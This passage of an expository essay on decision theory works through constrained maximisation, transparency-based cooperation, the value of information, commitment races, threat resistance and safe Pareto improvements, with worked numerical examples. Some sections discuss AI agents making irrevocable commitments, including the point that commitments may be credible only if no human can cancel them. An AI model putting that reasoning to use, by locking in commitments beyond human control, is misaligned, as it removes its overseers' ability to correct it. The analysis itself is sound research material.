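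p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/r.

If half the population is constrained, constrained maximisers do better than straightforward ones only if p is more than three times q. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.2, for example, constrained maximisers average 0.433 and straightforward ones average 0.4.

The calculation leaves out meetings in which one constrained maximiser recognises the other but is not recognised herself, so she cooperates and the other defects. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen 1994) extends the argument to allow for this accidental exploitation. Suppose a constrained maximiser recognises another with probability s, and mistakes a straightforward maximiser for a constrained one with probability m. With Gauthier's payoffs, the condition keeps the same form, with s/m in place of p/q. If people are equally accurate about both types, s is their accuracy and m is 1 − s.

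| Share of constrained maximisers | s/m must exceed | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 | 68% |
| 50% | 3 | 75% |
| 10% | 11 | 92% |
| 1% | 101 | 99% |

These requirements are high because the gains from cooperation are small. If cooperating gave the other person 1,000 times what the cooperator gave up, and half the population was constrained, an accuracy above 0.5005 would be enough, the same threshold as for a free commitment in Newcomb's problem with the usual prizes.

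Franssen also objects that the argument arguably fits only a single person joining a population that follows fixed rules rather than choosing rationally. Gauthier's formula does take r as given, although r depends on what everyone chooses. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.2, constrained maximisers do better only if they already make up more than a third of the population. Below that share, each of them would do better to become a straightforward maximiser, which reduces the share further. The formula can therefore explain why cooperation lasts among people who already cooperate, but not how it starts.

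In *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993), Frank, Gilovich and Regan tested how well people recognise cooperators. Participants spent half an hour together before they played a single Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted each other's choices. Their predictions were substantially more accurate than chance.

The experiment supports Gauthier's assumption that people are translucent, but beating chance doesn't guarantee that his condition holds. Suppose observers expected cooperation from 90 percent of cooperators and 60 percent of defectors. They would beat chance, but s/m would be only 1.5. With Gauthier's payoffs, s/m has to exceed 2 even if nearly everyone is constrained.

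### Believing that one's intentions show

A person might cooperate because she thinks her partner would notice if she decided to defect. In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2018) consider someone who intends to cooperate and is wondering whether to defect instead. Cooperating lowers her payoff by c and raises her partner's by b. She thinks her partner will cooperate with probability β. She also thinks that if she switches to defecting, her partner will detect this with probability α and defect too.

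If she cooperates, she expects βb − c. If she defects, she expects (1 − α)βb. Cooperating is therefore rational for her if

αβb ≥ c.

The product αβ is D, the amount by which her defection would lower her partner's chance of cooperating. Suppose c is $1, b is $5 and β is 0.6. She expects $2 from cooperating and (1 − α) × $3 from defecting, so she should cooperate if α is at least one third. If b were only $2, α would have to be at least 0.83.

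Cooperation may require less transparency from each person in a larger group. Suppose each of N people has a dollar, and every dollar contributed pays 50 cents to everyone, including the contributor. A person who keeps her dollar is then 50 cents better off than if she had contributed it. But suppose each of the others would contribute with probability one half, unless they detect her decision to keep the dollar, which each does independently with probability α. Those who detect it contribute nothing, so she expects to lose (N − 1) × α × 25 cents. She should therefore contribute if α is at least 0.5 in a group of five, or at least 0.1 in a group of 21. This fits experiments that Capraro and Halpern cite, in which people contributed more in larger groups.

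In Capraro and Halpern's theory, α is how likely a person thinks it is that others can read her, whether or not they can. Participants in most such experiments are anonymous and play over computers, so the true chance of detection is zero. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people carry over beliefs from everyday meetings, where faces and voices do reveal intentions. The 2016 version of their paper also cites research by Gilovich and colleagues, who found that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies. Such beliefs may explain why people cooperate with strangers, but someone whose α is too high can lose money by cooperating.

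### Seeing one number

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) let each agent see only a single number that measures how different the two agents' policies are. In their main example, each agent's policy is a threshold. The agent cooperates if the number it sees is no higher than its threshold, and otherwise defects. The number is the distance between the two thresholds plus random noise, drawn separately for each agent and uniformly from 0 to 1.

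Suppose the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.75, which are 0.25 apart. The agent with the lower threshold cooperates if its noise is at most 0.25, which has a 25 percent chance of happening. The other cooperates if its noise is at most 0.5, which has a 50 percent chance.

If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate, and with G at 3 each gets 3. If one agent lowered its threshold to 0.9, it would cooperate 80 percent of the time and the other agent would cooperate 90 percent of the time. The first agent would gain 0.2 from its own defections and lose 0.3 from the other agent's. Any reduction makes an agent's own defection rise twice as fast as the other agent's, so cooperation is stable if G is at least 2. Raising the threshold above 1 doesn't help either, because it also makes the agents less alike.

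When the thresholds are equal, the number the agents see is only noise. In Bagwell's game, a follower certain of the leader's move would ignore a noisy signal. These agents cannot ignore the number, because they choose their policies before seeing it.

The agents may still cooperate less than they could. Any shared threshold between 0 and 1 is stable if G is at least 2, and so is defecting every time. At a shared threshold of 0.5, for example, each agent cooperates half the time and gets 2 on average. The kind of noise matters too. If it follows a bell curve and G is 2, the shared threshold cannot be above the peak of the curve, so the agents cooperate at most half the time.

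### Seeing one bit

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, for any outcome that gives each agent at least its minimax payoff, a signal with only two values, 0 and 1, can make that outcome an equilibrium. Each agent's policy is to play its part in the outcome if it sees 0, and to hold the other agent down to its minimax payoff if it sees 1. The signal is 0 if both agents have submitted exactly these policies, and 1 otherwise.

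Someone has to design the signal for the particular outcome, and it need not measure similarity in any ordinary sense. For example, when G is 2, one such signal supports an outcome in which one agent always cooperates and gets 4/3, while the other cooperates two thirds of the time and gets 7/3. This signal indicates a match between two different policies, but a mismatch if both agents submit the same policy of always cooperating on seeing 0.

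The theorem shows that the agents need to learn only one bit, but the mediator that produces this signal needs to know much more. The mediator would have to examine both policies, know which outcome they should produce, and report truthfully.

More natural signals rule out the lopsided outcomes in games like this one. Oesterheld and colleagues consider signals that are symmetric between the players, lowest when one player is a copy of the other, and uninformative or nearly so when high. They show that with such a signal, both players get the same payoff in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both. If one player got less, it could do better by copying the other's policy.

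The signal also has to be credible, though it can make mistakes. Suppose the agents cooperate on seeing 0 and defect on seeing 1. The signal wrongly reports a mismatch with probability f when both have kept to their policies, and correctly reports one with probability d when an agent has switched to always defecting. Keeping to the policy is worth f + G(1 − f), and switching is worth 1 + G(1 − d), so keeping to it is at least as good if

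G(d − f) ≥ 1 − f.

If G is 3 and the false alarm rate is 10 percent, the signal must catch at least 40 percent of defectors. If an agent could forge a match, the signal would catch no defectors (d = 0), and both agents would do better to defect.

### Learning to cooperate

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether neural networks could find a cooperative equilibrium in a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating required a network to produce a particular mathematical function. Mutual cooperation was worth −1 and mutual defection −5. Two networks saw a noisy measure of how different they were and took turns adjusting to each other. In 26 runs that started from random networks, they generally ended in mutual defection and averaged about −5.26.

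In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random networks. All 28 pairs learned to cooperate when the measured difference was small and to move towards defection as it grew. Most pairs cooperated almost fully at first, but quickly unlearned part of this when the two networks in each pair began adjusting to each other. After that adjustment, 26 pairs still cooperated partially, and the average payoff over all 28 runs was about −2.77. So the equilibria can survive self-interested learning, but the networks needed the initial training to reach them.

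In *Parametric Open Source Games*, Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026) found a similar obstacle in a simpler model. Each agent has one adjustable number, and its chance of cooperating depends on its own number and, with weight γ, on the other agent's. If an agent raises its number slightly from the midpoint, its own chance of cooperating rises, and the other agent's rises by γ times as much. For the payoffs used here, selfish learning therefore moves towards cooperation if γ exceeds 1/G, the same threshold as for D.

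The weight was fixed in that model. When neural networks had to learn both how to act and how strongly to depend on each other, they reached high payoffs if the weight started at 1.5. Networks that started with no dependence on each other did not reliably develop it, even though each had full access to the other's parameters.

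## When binding oneself early does harm

Agents that cooperate by reading each other base their acts on what they find. An agent that fixes its act beforehand cannot do this or use anything else it learns later. This loss is easy to overlook in Newcomb's problem, where an agent usually learns nothing useful between committing and choosing, but in other problems it can be larger than the gain from committing.

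### What waiting is worth

Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* describes a bettor who can back a horse called Red Rum at even odds and may first listen to a free tip. Suppose the stake is $100 and she believes the following.

| Tip | Chance of this tip | Red Rum's chance of winning | Value of betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 60% | 80% | $60 |
| Unfavourable | 40% | 30% | −$40 |

If she bets without listening, she expects 0.6 × $60 − 0.4 × $40 = $20. If she listens and bets only after a favourable tip, she expects 0.6 × $60 = $36. Waiting for the tip is worth $16, so binding herself to bet before hearing it is worthwhile only if it brings her more than $16 in some other way.

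The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of the proof in work by Ramsey, Savage and the Polish logician Hosiasson, who published hers in 1931. With P(o) for the probability of an observation and u(o, a) for the expected payoff of act a after it, the result is

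Σ P(o) × max u(o, a) ≥ max Σ P(o) × u(o, a),

where each maximum is over the available acts. On the left, the agent picks the best act after each observation. On the right, it picks one act for all of them. The left side cannot be smaller, because the agent is free to pick the same act every time. The two sides are equal only if a single act is best whatever the agent observes.

Good's proof assumes that nothing in the agent's surroundings depends on whether it looks for more information. In a case from *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, an agent can check the weather through a window before choosing between a black box and a white one, though the weather has nothing to do with the money inside. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if she expected the agent to look, and otherwise $2 in the white box. The agent thinks the two equally likely. If it doesn't look, CDT recommends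 the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If it looks, it will become confident that she foresaw this and take the black box, which is worth 50 cents on average by its present beliefs. A follower of CDT should therefore not look.

Ahmed and Salow argue that the result can fail even without a predictor. Someone glances at an unmarked clock whose hand has 60 possible positions, and can only narrow its position down to three neighbouring ones, with the true one in the middle. If the hand is at an odd number, two of the three are even, so she becomes two-thirds confident that the number is even. She will then pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the number is even, and lose. If the hand is at an even number, she will lose the same kind of bet on odd. The example requires that she cannot tell which three positions remain, since otherwise she could infer the middle one. Whether evidence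 can work like this is disputed, but most information that agents wait for, such as a weather report, isn't of this kind.

### Fixed acts and full policies

Ahmed and Salow think the better advice is to make one's act depend on the answer to a question whenever this is free. The bettor could program a computer to bet only if the tip is favourable. This would bind her completely, and she would still expect $36 even if she never heard the tip.

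An unconditional commitment fixes one act for every observation, so the agent loses whatever it would have gained by acting on what it observes. Binding oneself to a full policy, which specifies an act for each observation, avoids this loss if the agent has foreseen the observations and judged correctly what they mean. But a policy with many conditions is harder for others to predict than a commitment to a single act.

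Partial commitments can be worse than none. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2024) gives an example in which one of two rival firms must publicly commit to one of two sets of outputs, either those from 1/8 to 1/3 or all the others. In one equilibrium the firm chooses the first set, produces 1/3 and earns about 0.08, because both firms expect that it would produce only 1/8 if it chose the second set. It would have earned 0.12 if the two firms had chosen their outputs at the same time, with no commitment beforehand. If the firm were also free not to commit, it could be sure of earning 0.12.

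### Cases that nobody foresaw

Suppose the bettor programs her computer and then reads that the tipster has taken a bribe, so that a favourable tip now means only a 30 percent chance of winning. The computer will still place the bet, which now has an expected value of −$40. If she had not committed herself in advance, she could have kept her money.

Commitments against an opponent carry the same risk. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or dare the other by driving straight. Suppose one driver's payoffs are as follows, and the other's are the same with the roles exchanged.

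| | Other driver swerves | Other driver dares |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | −0.5 | −1 |
| Dare | 0 | −10 |

*Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, describes a driver, Alice, who sees the other driver's move before making her own. The other driver predicts her policy perfectly and chooses his best reply. If she would swerve on seeing him dare, he dares, and she gets −1. If she would dare whatever he does, he swerves and she gets 0, so she gains by committing to dare.

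Now suppose some drivers dare whatever her policy is. If she gives probability p to meeting one, a policy of daring is worth −10p and a policy of swerving when the other driver dares is worth −1, so she should commit to daring only if p is below 1/10. If she puts p at 1 percent, she will commit and expect to lose 0.1. But if 30 percent of drivers are actually like this, she will lose 3 on average, three times what she would have lost by swerving.

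Alice may also never have thought of such drivers. Her policy still includes an act for when the other driver dares, but she chose it believing no one would. If someone does, she learns that she misunderstood the game, and she crashes if she keeps to her policy. In Bomb, by contrast, the agent had at least considered the fatal case when it ranked its policies.

### Commitment races

An agent that took longer to think would overlook fewer cases. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that agents may still have a strong motive to commit quickly. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and do not care whether their options result from someone's earlier bad behaviour. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if resisting would be worse for it, and makes threats when it expects others to give in. Whichever of two such agents commits first can largely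 control what the other does.

In Chicken, a driver can commit to driving straight by throwing her steering wheel out of the window. If the other driver sees this in time, he swerves, so she gets 0 and he gets −1. Each driver therefore wants to commit first, and does badly by waiting too long. In Kokotajlo's sense, an agent commits first if it commits before learning of the other's commitment, regardless of clock time. If both drivers throw out their wheels before seeing the other do it, both get −10.

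Suppose each driver must decide whether to throw out his steering wheel without seeing the other's choice. A driver who keeps his wheel will see a committed opponent in time to swerve, and if both keep their wheels, both swerve. Let q be the probability that the other driver commits. Committing is worth −10q and waiting is worth −q − 0.5(1 − q), so committing is better if q is below 1/19, or about 5 percent. In the equilibrium where both drivers randomise, each commits with probability 1/19, and they crash on average once in 361 games. Each then loses about 0.53 on average, compared with 0.5 if neither could commit.

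Agents can also come into conflict when each only wants to protect itself. Kokotajlo imagines two artificial agents that resolve to punish anyone who bullies them but disagree about what counts as bullying. Suppose they have 10 tons of grain to divide, and the first agent can use all of it but the second can use only 6 tons. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two gains, gives each agent 5 tons. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each agent the same share of the most it could have gained, gives the first 6.25 tons and the second 3.75. If the first agent has committed to Kalai–Smorodinsky and the second to Nash, they demand 11.25 tons between them, and each regards the other as the bully.

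Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may commit before they are wise enough to choose well, because each benefits individually from committing sooner, even though all would benefit from learning more first. He adds that becoming updateless is like making a great many commitments at once, so agents have a reason to do that early too. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) raises a related concern about people who delegate to AI agents. A commitment may be credible only if no human can cancel it, so people racing to commit have a reason to give up control.

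Kokotajlo says he is not certain this is a big problem. The Chicken calculation somewhat supports his doubt, because fear of a crash keeps the drivers from committing 18 times in 19. The danger is greater if agents underestimate how likely the other is to commit. A driver who puts that chance, q, at 1 percent will always throw out her wheel, and if the other driver reasons the same way, they will always crash.

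### Refusing to give in

An agent that always yields to credible threats invites them, but it could instead adopt a policy of refusing. Suppose a threatener can demand $1,000 and, if refused, do $10,000 of damage at a cost of $500 to himself. He expects a victim to yield unless he learns otherwise. If he learns of or predicts a refusal policy before making the threat, he won't make it, because carrying it out would cost him $500 and gain him nothing.

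Let d be the probability that the threatener learns the victim's policy in time. A policy of yielding loses the victim $1,000, and a policy of refusing loses (1 − d) × $10,000 on average, so refusing is better only if d is above 90 percent. A victim whose policy of refusing nobody can detect gains nothing from it and suffers the full damage. Refusal can also protect strangers if it is common enough. If more than two thirds of victims refuse, a threatener who knows only this will expect to lose money by making threats.

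A policy of refusing to give in to threats doesn't deter someone who would gain from carrying them out. A bank will repossess a house when the borrower stops paying, whatever the borrower's policy is, because it would rather have the house than an unpaid loan.

The policy also fails against a threatener who committed before learning of it. Suppose he bound himself to make the demand and carry out the threat if refused, because he expected victims to yield, while the victim bound herself to refuse, because she expected threateners to check her policy first. The victim loses $10,000 and the threatener loses $500. The threatener would have been wiser not to commit, but that doesn't help the victim once he has. Either policy would have worked against an opponent who learned of it before committing.

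In a dispute over shares, an agent can accept an unfair demand some of the time without making it profitable. If the first agent demands 6.25 tons of grain, the second can accept with a probability just below 80 percent. The first agent then expects slightly less than the 5 tons it would get from an equal split, so it gains nothing by demanding more. If it does so anyway, the second agent gets about 3 tons on average instead of none. But they still fail to agree about one time in five, and the second agent needs to know the first one's payoffs to work out the right probability.

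### Making a commitment depend on the other side's

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, one player's unconditional commitment cannot bring about mutual cooperation, because the other player would exploit it. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) contrasts this with conditional commitments, which Kalai and colleagues studied in 2010. If both players commit to cooperate on condition that the other has made the same commitment, mutual cooperation becomes stable, as in a program equilibrium, and neither has to go first.

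These commitments require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical, and two agents may write their conditions in incompatible forms. They also don't settle how to divide a gain. Each of the two agents with the grain could offer to share it on condition that the other accepts its idea of fairness, and they would still be 1.25 tons apart. Conditional commitments can also make coercion easier. As *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out, ransomware is more effective if the hacker can credibly promise to restore the victim's data after payment.

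### Leaving room for new considerations

Macé and colleagues propose that an agent should keep to its policy when it learns something it had foreseen, but reconsider when it thinks of a possibility for the first time. The agent remains updateless, but it replaces its original prior with the one it should have had if it had known of this possibility at the outset, and follows the policy that would have been best under that new prior.

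Suppose that when Alice sees the other driver dare, she realizes that some drivers always dare. If she decides she should have given such drivers a probability of 20 percent, a policy of daring was worth −2 and a policy of swerving −1, so she swerves. But an ordinary driver can predict this and dare in order to make her think of drivers who always dare. She then swerves for him too, although he would have swerved for a more stubborn Alice.

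Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot in general both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the policy that its corrected prior favours. They would accept the exploitation. With the numbers above, this is the better choice, because Alice loses 1 against ordinary drivers, who make up 80 percent, but saves 9 against the rest. But their proposal doesn't specify how she should arrive at the 20 percent, and if her estimate were below 10 percent, she would keep daring.

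### Giving up a demand together

Agents could agree that no commitment becomes binding until a fixed delay has passed, during which each can see the others' commitments and withdraw its own. Two drivers who had both announced that they would not swerve could then both back down. But each would prefer the other to withdraw first, so a simple delay may only move the race to the end of the delay. It also doesn't stop an agent from binding itself outside the agreement.

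Another approach reduces the harm from incompatible demands without changing the demands or requiring the parties to agree on what is fair. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, considers two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. They could have agreed beforehand that, if bargaining failed, they would simulate a war and accept the result instead of fighting a real one. DiGiovanni calls a change like this a safe Pareto improvement because it makes every party better off whatever their original strategies were.

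An agent can also give its successor a surrogate goal, a new goal that the successor cares about slightly more than the original one. A threatener then gains more by threatening the surrogate, and if he carries out the threat, he does less harm to what the agent originally valued. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, if he suspects a trick and threatens the original goal anyway, the agent is no worse off than without the surrogate, because it still cares about the original goal and responds to threats against it.

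Less destructive conflict may tempt agents to demand more. If a simulated war does almost no damage, an agent that would have asked for 60 percent might ask for 80, and its opponent may refuse to take part for that reason. DiGiovanni suggests that an agent should take part only if the other side's demands are the same as they would have been had the agent refused. The agent must therefore verify what the other side would have done in a situation that didn't occur. Agents may also insist on different improvements, which recreates the original bargaining problem. A hasty commitment can rule out all of these improvements.

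Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study improvements that rely on commitments the parties can verify afterwards. For some settings, they give efficient methods for deciding whether such an improvement exists, but they prove that the problem is computationally hard in others, so agents in a hurry to commit may not have time to solve it.
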